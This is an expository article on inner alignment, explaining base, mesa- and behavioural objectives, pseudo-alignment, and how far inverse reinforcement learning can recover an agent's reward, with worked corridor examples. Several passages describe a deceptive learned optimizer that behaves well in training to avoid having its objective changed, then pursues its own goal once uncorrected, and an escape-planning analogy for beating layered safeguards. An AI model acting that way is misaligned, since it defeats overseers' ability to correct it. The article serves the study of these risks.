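# Behavioural objective, base objective and objective robustness in learned optimizers

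## What an agent is trained on and what it may come to pursue

The behavioural objective of a trained AI system is the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. The base objective is the loss or reward that the training process used to select that system. Training favours systems that score well on the base objective, so the two objectives tend to look alike during training, but nothing in the procedure makes them agree in situations that training left out. In those situations, a system may keep its skill but use it to pursue something its designers never intended. AI safety researchers therefore give the two objectives separate names.

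*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of this vocabulary. It focuses mainly on trained systems that themselves search for good actions, but one can ask whether any given trained agent pursues what its training rewarded.

### Policies, returns and levels

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a number, the reward. The reward function fixes that number for every state and action. The policy is the rule that leads from what the agent observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network implements the policy, and training consists in adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a terminal state.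 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return at step t as the sum of the rewards from then on, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

When γ is below 1, early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. When γ = 1, the return is simply the sum of the rewards. Training aims to produce a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over all chance outcomes.

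Agents often train on many versions of one task, which researchers call levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol for Procgen, a collection of games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels, and the experimenters then measure its score over the full range of levels, with no further training. The training distribution specifies which situations occur in training and how often. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the agent encounters afterwards.

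*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts a label Y from an input X. It expresses distribution shift as P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target), where the source is the domain of the training data and the target is the domain of the test data. Training minimizes the model's average error over the source, but its average error over the target can still be high.

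### Being optimized and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. In deep learning it is usually some form of gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. Training produces a learned algorithm, a term chosen to be neutral because the algorithm may or may not be an optimizer itself.

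Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent searches through weights, and a planning program searches through plans. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because nothing in it compares alternatives, even though a designer chose its shape to keep water in the bottle and it does so very reliably. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either, although training optimized them for low error.

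The bottle cap example comes from Filan (2018), *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan concluded that a good definition of an optimizer has to refer to the system's internal workings, though he admitted that he did not have one. Under a definition based only on effects, a system optimizes whatever would be much lower if the system were absent or behaved at random. The cap would then optimize for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver would optimize his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a working liver. Hubinger and colleagues, who propose their own definition, also concede that no general and precise one exists, so it can be hard to decide whether a given network is an optimizer.

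If the learned algorithm does search, it is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer and a meta-optimizer is one level above it. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and does not imply a smaller agent inside it. The criterion of its internal search is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, or train a model to supply it, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion arose in training and produced good scores there. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses this vocabulary and points out that mesa-optimizers could arise not only in reinforcement learning but in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word.

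Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want, and inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. A system that does not search has no mesa-objective, so it cannot have an inner alignment problem. It still has a behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues identify with the reward function that a perfect method of inference would recover from its behaviour.

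Why would training produce a second optimizer at all? For tic-tac-toe it has no need to, since a short list of rules plays perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strong programs of 2019 had a search procedure that their programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues put the contrast into a toy model. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimization in bits, one for every halving of the set of candidates. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a learned algorithm that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spreads the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives

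(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks, while the second stays whole, because the learned algorithm can direct its entire search at the situation in front of it. In varied environments the balance therefore tips towards learned search. The paper itself warns that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and it says nothing about which objective the learned search will have.

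In 2019 the case for mesa-optimizers was almost entirely theoretical. Evidence has since come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They could tell from its activations which direction the agent would later push a box from a given square, and they could make it follow other plans by altering those activations.

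Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Groups of activations store candidate paths, which grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Negative values spread back from obstacles and prune the dead ends. When the researchers wiped what these path activations stored, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining activations. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

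Taufeeque and colleagues also found a small mismatch with the base objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path activations do not encode a plan's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban. Under the 2019 definition, the evidence is strong for internal planning but less direct for an objective "explicitly represented" inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues say only that the path activations resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each move is, and they list several ways the activations differ from one.

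### What remains of the base objective after training

During training, the reward affects the agent only through gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using the return computed from the agent's actions. The agent's action at any moment depends on its observation and its current weights. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so doubling the reward function, reversing its sign or deleting it would not affect the behaviour of an agent that does not observe its reward. This is what Hubinger and colleagues mean when they write that a trained system's output "no longer depends on the base objective". The base objective shaped the weights, but if the agent is a learned optimizer, its actions now come from a search that uses the mesa-objective. After a distribution shift, one should therefore expect those actions to serve the mesa-objective more dependably than the base objective.

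Hubinger argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP that continuing to train an agent while it is in use does not remove the problem. Each new situation is still one that earlier training did not contain, and the agent acts in it before any correction arrives. Continued training can help repair mistakes, but only those that can be undone.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and disputes that a reward function is the kind of thing an agent would adopt as a goal. In the common training methods it discusses, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain circumstances. On this view, one should ask which habits and aims a schedule of rewards produces, rather than presume that the agent will naturally acquire a copy of the reward function. This view is compatible with the 2019 distinction, but it makes a mismatch somewhat less surprising.

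Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between robustly aligned and pseudo-aligned learned optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not across the data it may meet later in testing, deployment or further training. A pseudo-aligned system can perform flawlessly in training, but its objective will still differ from the base objective in some environment.

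Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, which they call "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, though they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. To a first approximation, evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, including the copies relatives carry), but humans pursue their own aims and sometimes decide not to have children.

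### The red door

A toy example from the same paper shows the difference more clearly. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which in the training mazes is the same as rewarding the agent for reaching something red. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

A corridor can illustrate the same point as the maze. The agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. In every training level, one end, chosen by a coin toss, has a red door and the other is empty. Reaching a door gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and γ = 1. An agent that always walks left averages ½, and so does one that wanders at random. To average 1, a policy has to respond to what it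 sees, and a successful one walks two cells towards the red door.

The training reward does not determine whether such a policy responds to doors or to red objects. Any sequence of moves in a training level earns the same return under "1 for a door" as under "1 for something red", so every change to the weights would be the same under either reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that if the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. According to Hubinger on AXRP, the result depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data just as well.

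Suppose that after training, a share q of the levels are of a new kind, with a blue door at one end and a red object that is not a door at the other. The remaining 1 − q look as before. Doors still give a reward of 1 and being red still adds nothing, so the reward rule is unchanged. But the link between red and door no longer holds in the new levels. Liu and colleagues would class that link as a spurious correlation, a non-causal regularity in the training data that changes in the test data.

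Suppose three agents all score perfectly in training. The door-seeker goes to doors of any colour. The red-seeker goes to whatever is red. The third agent goes to the red door in familiar levels and stands still in unfamiliar ones. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this third case in a footnote, where they say that the agent might fail to generalize at all. Each agent's average score is (1 − q) × 1 + q × s, where s is its score in a new level.

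| Agent | Familiar level | New level | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-seeker | Reaches the red door: 1 | Reaches the blue door: 1 | 1 |
| Red-seeker | Reaches the red door: 1 | Reaches the red object: 0 | 1 − q |
| Stands still when the level is unfamiliar | Reaches the red door: 1 | Stays in the middle: 0 | 1 − q |

At q = 0.3 the agents' average scores on the base objective are 1, 0.7 and 0.7. These scores show how much worse the second and third agents do, but not that they fail in different ways. The third agent makes no progress in the new corridor. The red-seeker crosses it as efficiently as before but always ends up at the wrong end, which is a failure of what later papers call objective robustness.

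Hubinger and colleagues describe the door-seeking agent in their maze as robustly aligned and the red-seeking one as pseudo-aligned. These labels apply to systems that search, so they need some care in the corridor. A fixed rule, "step towards red", would reproduce the red-seeker's every move without searching, so it would have no mesa-objective, though an observer could still say what its behaviour appears to optimize.

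## The behavioural objective and its definition by inverse reinforcement learning

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective informally as what a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and operationally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. IRL starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function.

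### The reward-result gap

The idea of a "perfect" IRL comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to train agents on learned rewards. A reward model learns what a user wants from their feedback on the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on the rewards this model produces. One advantage they saw was that anyone who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for. They also describe how this can fail through a reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's policy. They describe the recovered function as the one the agent "*seems* to be optimizing".

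They list many causes. Rewards may be too sparse, of the wrong order of magnitude, or poorly shaped, meaning that the smaller rewards along the way guide the learner badly. Training may stall early because its settings were badly chosen. The agent may explore too little, which can cause even an agent that updates its beliefs flawlessly to miss the best policy. The agent may face different situations after training, or an adversary may feed it misleading inputs.

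Most of these causes don't involve an agent acquiring a goal of its own. Suppose a learner in the corridor finds a door at the left end early, never tries the right end, and always goes left afterwards. It averages ½ and behaves like an agent that cares about the left end, although it has merely learned badly. The reward-result gap covers both this case and the red-seeker's. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may have to tailor the reward model to an agent's particular shortcomings, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe states, as well as capture what humans intend.

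Hubinger and colleagues add that a misaligned mesa-optimizer produces a kind of reward-result gap, because a learned optimizer whose mesa-objective differs from the base objective will come to behave in ways that differ from the base objective too. They also describe the gap more loosely, as the difference between what a learned algorithm "is observed to be doing" and what its programmers want. Under the 2018 definition, by contrast, an agent that faithfully maximizes a badly built reward model has no reward-result gap, even if its programmers dislike the result.

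### Working backwards in the corridor

The five-cell corridor is small enough to do the inference by hand. An observer first records the policy: in every familiar level, the agent walks two cells towards the red door. She then writes down what it could have done instead (go left, go right or stay) and where each move leads. Next she takes a candidate reward function R and works out two numbers, the expected return J that the observed policy π earns under R and the highest expected return that any policy could earn. She keeps R if the two are equal:

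J(π, R) = max over all policies π′ of J(π′, R)

Under "1 for reaching a door", the policy earns 1 and no policy earns more, so this reward remains a candidate. Under "1 for reaching the right-hand end", the policy earns only ½ on average, because the door is on the right half the time. An agent that always walked right would earn 1, so this reward is ruled out. A reward of −1 for every step remains a candidate, since the policy earns −2 and no route out of the corridor is shorter. A reward of 0 for everything also remains, because every policy is equally good under it.

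The observer can repeat the exercise with the new levels, which have a blue door at one end and a red object at the other. The three agents now behave differently.

| Candidate reward | Any of the three, familiar levels only | Door-seeker, all levels | Red-seeker, all levels | Agent that stands still in new levels, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching a door | Fits | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
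| 1 for reaching something red | Fits | Ruled out | Fits | Ruled out |
| 1 for reaching a red door | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| −1 for every step | Fits | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| 0 for everything | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 1 for reaching the right-hand end | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The new levels distinguish a reward for doors from a reward for redness, but they can't rule out "1 for reaching a red door". They contain no red doors, so all behaviour in them earns the same under that reward. IRL therefore returns a set of reward functions, and theorems about IRL concern how far further observation can shrink that set.

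### An objective for bottle caps

Another candidate objective would fit every column of the table. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to anything else. Hubinger and colleagues use it to argue that any system, including a brick, has a behavioural objective.

The construction works if the reward comes once, at the end of the episode, and depends on the whole history, meaning the sequence of actions and observations. The red-seeker then earns 1, and any departure from its usual moves earns 0. If the objective instead gave a reward of 1 for each step that matched the red-seeker's own choice, another agent could score higher than the red-seeker. In a familiar level the red-seeker would earn 2, but an agent that stepped towards the door, stepped back and then walked to the door would earn 3, since three of its four steps match.

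For the formal version, Hubinger and colleagues point to a passage in which Leike and colleagues also reward whole histories, but to show that some reward function produces aligned behaviour. Leike and colleagues let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If H is not empty, every optimal policy stays inside it, so such a reward function must exist. If H is instead the set of histories a system actually produces, the same construction gives an objective for any system.

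By this definition, a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it meets in every situation. An observer can't write this objective down without already knowing everything the cap does, so it gives her no new predictions. For an agent that seeks red things, a reward of 1 for reaching something red is far shorter to write than a list of the agent's moves, and she can use it to predict where the agent will go in a level that nobody has tried.

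Hubinger and colleagues expect optimizers to have behavioural objectives of this more useful sort, because a search that systematically favours plans scoring high on one criterion should look from outside like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction. They present this as an assumption and add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. They also use the term inconsistently. Their online glossary, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, describes the behavioural objective as what "an optimizer" appears to be optimizing for, which would exclude the bottle cap and the fixed rule in the corridor. Applying the term to non-optimizers as well is more practical, because an observer often cannot tell whether a trained network searches.

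### Where the two objectives come apart

A system can have a clear behavioural objective without a mesa-objective, because the behavioural objective describes the system's conduct, while a mesa-objective is part of its mechanism. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post written in reply to the 2019 paper, describes a small network trained on a game with chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn the game's reward, and the network outputs the move that brings it closer to one. If it sees no key, it follows the wall. The only selection inside the network is the last step, which picks the highest of its output numbers, though someone watching would suppose that it compares plans by how many keys they yield.

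*Selection vs Control* makes a similar point with guided missiles. A missile may keep a simple model of where its target is but calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. (The post's author was unsure whether real missiles work this way.) Such a missile has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, though anyone watching it would readily say that its goal is to hit the target.

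In his AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Hubinger explained why the paper nevertheless defined optimizers by their internal workings. A network that searches for ways to meet an objective and one that relies on a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on the training data yet generalize very differently. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so a behavioural definition might make it easier to predict what training will produce. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behaviour, but pointed out that the inductive biases, which decide between equally successful networks, act on internals. Estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

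The behavioural definition also fits bundles of heuristics poorly. Another forum post describes a hypothetical lunar lander that trained only with red landing pads and sets its thrusters by three rules, for red ground to the left, to the right and directly below. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it lands in the crater, so "reach red ground" describes it well enough. The post then replaces the thruster settings with a large number of sophisticated subroutines, each for different circumstances. Hubinger replied that such an agent still optimizes, with an objective that switches from case to case. The post's author answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can write down a function that this person maximizes, but the instructions are the more natural description. As the cases multiply, the recovered objective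 becomes a list of what the system does, much like the bottle cap's objective.

A learned optimizer can also have a mesa-objective that its behaviour hides. In "suboptimality alignment", a term from the glossary by Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer with the wrong objective behaves as it should only because of some error or limitation. Deception is more worrying. Hubinger described to Filan an agent that has the mesa-objective of reaching a green arrow but has worked out that training selects for reaching the end of the maze. It goes to the end of the maze so that training will not change its objective, then goes to the arrow once nothing will correct it. An observer who saw only the training runs would infer the wrong objective and have no evidence against that inference.

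Humans are the hardest case, because a person may want above all to be happy and still do many things that make her less so. If happiness is her mesa-objective, an inference method that assumes all her choices are optimal will not recover it. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans are not mesa-optimizers at all under the definition in the 2019 paper, although that paper used them as an illustration. Its author argued in the comments that people usually weigh three or four alternatives at most, and that most of the optimization comes from the heuristics that bring those alternatives to mind.

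One commenter replied with the example of a prisoner who reads, exercises and socializes for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning his escape. Another inmate lives in much the same way but would leave only if she happened upon an open door. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, would hold her with 99.999% certainty, but the planner would arrange for all five to fail at once. On this view, safety depends on whether explicit search for ways to achieve a bad goal accounts for any appreciable part of the behaviour. An objective fitted to the first prisoner's typical day would miss his escape planning.

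### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

A reader of the paper's forum version accepted that a trained system may pursue something other than its base objective, but doubted that the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective were worth separating. The reader drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating a system as if it had goals is justified when this helps to predict its behaviour. A tree behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight on its leaves, and on this view it matters little whether it does so by internal search. The reader also argued that the mesa-objective is not necessarily the better guide to behaviour in new situations. A game-playing network that does no search may keep pursuing points wherever its estimates of future reward remain accurate. Conversely, an agent may plan with a learned model of its environment that is accurate only in situations like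 those in training. In other situations its search still aims at a high return, but knowing this does little to help predict what the agent will do.

One of the paper's authors answered that any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, but that knowing the mechanism at least helps locate the failure. If a system chooses by evaluating X, one should expect failures where that evaluation is poorly connected to the rest of the system. When a system only appears to optimize X, there is no way to know what sustains the appearance or when it will end. The example of the faulty planner seems to support the distinction more than undermine it, because both terms are needed to describe an agent whose search has one aim but whose behaviour no longer appears to serve it.

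The objection does show that much of the 2019 argument still holds without mesa-optimizers. In the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one of the paper's authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but kept the claim that a system's own goals, however they are described, are in general distinct from the reward that selected it.

### Every environment, or only some

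Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, argued that the behavioural objective and the mesa-objective are the same. He reasoned that the researcher is the true base optimizer, so from her position the agent is a mesa-optimizer and its behavioural objective is its mesa-objective. This does not follow under the 2019 definitions, because an agent that does no searching is not an optimizer, regardless of who built it. Harris later tried to define each objective by the experiments that would reveal it.

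He made his later proposal in the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post about the field's vocabulary. He proposed dividing the world into an agent and its environment, imagining the agent in every environment that the laws of physics allow, and noting what it does in each. Any objective consistent with all of those actions would count as a valid mesa-objective. A behavioural objective only has to be consistent with what the agent did in the environments where it has been tested. "1 for reaching a door" would therefore be one of the red-seeker's behavioural objectives until an experimenter tested the agent in one of the new levels.

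Harris thought this would clear up a confusion about competence. Suppose experiments leave X, Y and Z as possible objectives, and the agent then does badly at X in a new environment. The agent may have lost its skill, or may never have been pursuing X.

He later wrote that he had the definitions backwards. In the corrected version, the behavioural objective is what the agent turns out to pursue across all possible environments, and a mesa-objective is what it turns out to pursue across some subset of them. He now thought "perfect" IRL better fitted a setting in which an experimenter can vary the environment at will, which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had studied mathematically. He had also been wrong to assume that a mesa-optimizer never acts against its own mesa-objective, since the person who wants to be happy regularly acts against that goal.

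Under this correction, if every possible experiment were run on an agent, the only objective consistent with all of its actions may be a constant, which ranks all states equally. This might mean that the agent never pursues anything coherently, or that it coherently pursues different things in different environments. Any mention of an agent's mesa-objective would then need to specify the environments.

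The corrected version is the better reading of the behavioural objective in the 2019 text, since a perfect method of inference would hardly be limited to the tests that someone happened to run. Neither version matches the paper's account of the mesa-objective, because both define it through behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues hold that a system's internal workings determine it entirely. Another participant in the thread came closer to the paper by suggesting that a mesa-objective could be relative to a range of environments, provided that it was also a function of the model's internal features. The same participant doubted that anyone can move "the same agent" from one environment to another, because the boundary between agent and environment exists only in our descriptions. Harris granted that every such boundary is arbitrary, but he saw no way to answer the question "the mesa-objective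 of what?" without one.

### What "perfect" leaves open

The forum version of the paper introduced the definition by IRL with the words "more formally". A commenter objected that it was extremely far from a formal definition and that the phrase gave it "a veneer of precision". One of the authors agreed at once. The paper now says only that one "can operationalize" the behavioural objective in this way, but the glossary by Hubinger and colleagues still uses "Formally". The commenter named three things the definition leaves unsettled, and Harris's change of mind reveals a fourth.

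Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they assume that the agent is rational. The corridor calculation did, since it kept only the rewards under which the observed policy was optimal. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Rohin Shah about learning human goals, points out that people do not pursue their goals optimally. A method could instead model exactly how people fall short, but nobody knows how they do. Nobody knows this for trained agents either, so it is hard to tell whether their behaviour reflects a strange objective or a mistake.

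The definition also needs a list of the actions available to the system, because behaviour is evidence of an objective only if the system could have done something else. If a bottle cap has only one possible action, that action is optimal under every reward function, including one that rewards spilling water. If the observer imagines that the same cap could also have popped off, its behaviour fits the objective "keep the water in" but not "spill the water".

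A reward of 1 for reaching a red door fits all three agents in the table, and so does a reward of 0 for everything. A method that returns a single objective therefore needs a rule for choosing among those that fit. It also needs to specify what a reward may depend on. If rewards can depend on whole histories, the bottle cap's objective always fits, so Harris's result that only a constant fits assumes that rewards attach to states.

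Finally, the definition must specify which environments count. If only the training environments count, the agent that seeks doors and the agent that seeks red objects have the same behavioural objective, even though they behave differently in unfamiliar corridors. If all possible environments count, the two objectives differ, but they depend on situations in which no one will ever observe the agents.

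## How far behaviour determines an objective

Several reward functions remained possible after the corridor calculation, and observing more levels of the familiar kind would not have ruled them out. To see how much of this ambiguity is unavoidable, we assume that the agent acts optimally under some fixed reward function, or departs from the optimum only through random noise of a known form. We exclude agents of unknown rationality, whose objectives are even harder to infer. Most theorems on the subject require a discount factor below 1, so we set γ to 0.9 in the corridor.

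### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to two sources. They describe an environment by its states, its actions, the discount factor and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A separate reward function assigns a number R(s) to arriving in each state s.

Representational unidentifiability arises because some reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the optimal behaviour. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states acts the same as an agent with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. They treat reward functions that differ only in these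 ways as equivalent, and represent them all by the one that assigns 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only because their environments never end. In the corridor, an agent that earns 1 for reaching a door and an extra 1 for every step would collect a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by walking to the door, but 10 by standing still forever. Their result applies to the corridor only if each end is a state where the agent stays and keeps collecting reward.

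No experiment can rule out a constant reward function, such as the one that assigns 0 to everything in the corridor. Amin and Singh therefore require an inference method to recover the reward function only when it is not constant, and they accept any answer when it is.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two candidate objectives would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but not in those observed. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of cells that always takes a shortest path to a cell x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another cell, y, somewhat less than x and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Observing the agent with other arrangements of walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one such arrangement, the agent goes to y instead of x, which shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

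### Separating the candidates in the corridor

Four of the rewards that fit the training levels are 1 for reaching a door, 1 for reaching something red, 1 for reaching a red door, and −1 for every step. The earlier test level could not rule out the reward for red doors, but two other levels are enough to separate all four. In both, the agent starts one step from the left end and three steps from a red door at the right end. The left end has a blue door in one level and a red ball in the other.

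| Reward | Blue door on the left, red door on the right | Red ball on the left, red door on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching a door | Goes left | Goes right |
| 1 for reaching something red | Goes right | Goes left |
| 1 for reaching a red door | Goes right | Goes right |
| −1 for every step | Goes left | Goes left |

Discounting makes each agent strictly prefer the option it chooses. A reward of 1 is worth 1 if it arrives on the next step and 0.81 if it arrives on the third, so an agent that gets the same reward from every door takes the nearer one. The agent that loses 1 per step has a total discounted loss of 1 if it goes left and 2.71 if it goes right.

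The level with the blue door separates the reward for doors and the step penalty from the reward for redness and the reward for red doors. The level with the ball separates the reward for redness and the step penalty from the reward for doors and the reward for red doors. Neither level separates the two objectives within a group, so the observer needs both levels to tell all four apart.

No level would distinguish a reward of 1 for reaching a door from a reward of 2. These two levels also leave open many candidate objectives that nobody has listed, such as a reward for reaching any door except a green one.

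### The omnipotent experimenter

Amin and Singh show that a sufficiently powerful experimenter can remove all experimental ambiguity. She has a fixed set of d states and at least two actions, and she can set the probability that any action leads from any state to any other. After each change she sees the agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every state.

She first finds the best and worst states. She groups the states into pairs, and in each pair the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can contain d/2 such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and about log₂ d experiments leave one. She finds the worst state in the same way.

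She then turns these two states into traps that the agent can never leave. In every other state s, one action keeps the agent in s forever, and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent takes the gamble, R(s) is at most α·R(worst) + (1 − α)·R(best), and if it stays, R(s) is at least that much. She adjusts α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values for R(s) with each experiment. Since she can test all the states in one experiment, the number of experiments needed to reach precision ε grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

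The procedure recovers the reward function up to scale and an added constant, which is the most that can be determined from behaviour. However, it relies on strong assumptions. The reward must depend only on the state. The experimenter's list of states must also be detailed enough, because if it has one entry for "red thing", she cannot discover that the agent distinguishes balls from doors. Most importantly, the agent must act optimally for the same reward function in every environment she builds. A person who is told each environment's rules might come close to this, but a trained network with fixed weights generally will not, because it isn't retrained when she changes what the actions do, and the behaviour it learned earlier may make no sense under the new rules.

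Real experimenters also have fewer environments to choose from. Amin and Singh tested a version in which the experimenter could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. A greedy method chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it could. After 25 mazes, its largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

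### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

In most applications the environment stays the same, and the observer wants to know exactly which reward functions its data can't distinguish. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) answers this for the main kinds of data. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The results take the form "this behaviour determines R up to these transformations", which means that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if some combination of the transformations turns one into the other.

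Potential shaping is the oldest of these transformations. One assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with 0 for terminal states, and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent in the middle cell of the corridor reaches a door in two steps, first to the neighbouring cell and then to the door. Under R₁ these steps give rewards of 0 and 1, so the return from the middle cell is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the neighbouring cell has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second becomes 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The return is still 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9. The agent also gains nothing overall by stepping into the neighbouring cell and back, because it gains 1.8 and then loses 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8.

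The same happens along every route. Potential shaping lowers the return from a state s by Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so it cannot change which action is best. But R₂ gives a bonus for entering an empty cell and a penalty for reaching the door, so someone reading it might conclude that the agent's objective is to avoid doors.

S′-redistribution applies when an action can have more than one outcome. It changes the rewards for individual outcomes while preserving the expected reward of each action in each state, taken over the states the action may lead to. Suppose the floor in front of the door is slippery, so that a step towards the door succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping also averages 0.8, so an agent that maximizes expected return would behave identically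 under both. Rewards for outcomes that cannot occur can take any value.

Optimality-preserving transformations form a much larger class, which includes both of these as well as multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues count R₂ as such a transformation of R₁ if one can find a number Ψ(s) for every state such that, for every action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γ·Ψ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here E is the average over the possible successor states S′. Ψ(s) turns out to be the highest return that an agent can expect from s under R₂. The condition then requires the actions that were optimal before to achieve that return and all other actions to fall short of it, by any amount.

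### What optimal and noisy behaviour determine

According to Skalse and colleagues, an optimal policy determines the reward function up to optimality-preserving transformations if the policy gives every optimal action a positive probability. In the corridor, this condition excludes a reward of 0 for everything, because every move would then be optimal and the agent would sometimes take each one. It also excludes a reward of −1 for every step, because an agent rewarded only for finishing quickly would sometimes walk to the empty end. It is doubtful that trained networks meet the condition, since nothing in gradient descent makes a network spread its choices over all equally good actions. Without the condition, both rewards are candidates again.

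Even with the condition, an optimal policy shows only which actions are best, not how bad the others are. For example, an agent that earns 1 for reaching a door walks straight to it, and so does one that also loses 1 whenever it stands still. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, two reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

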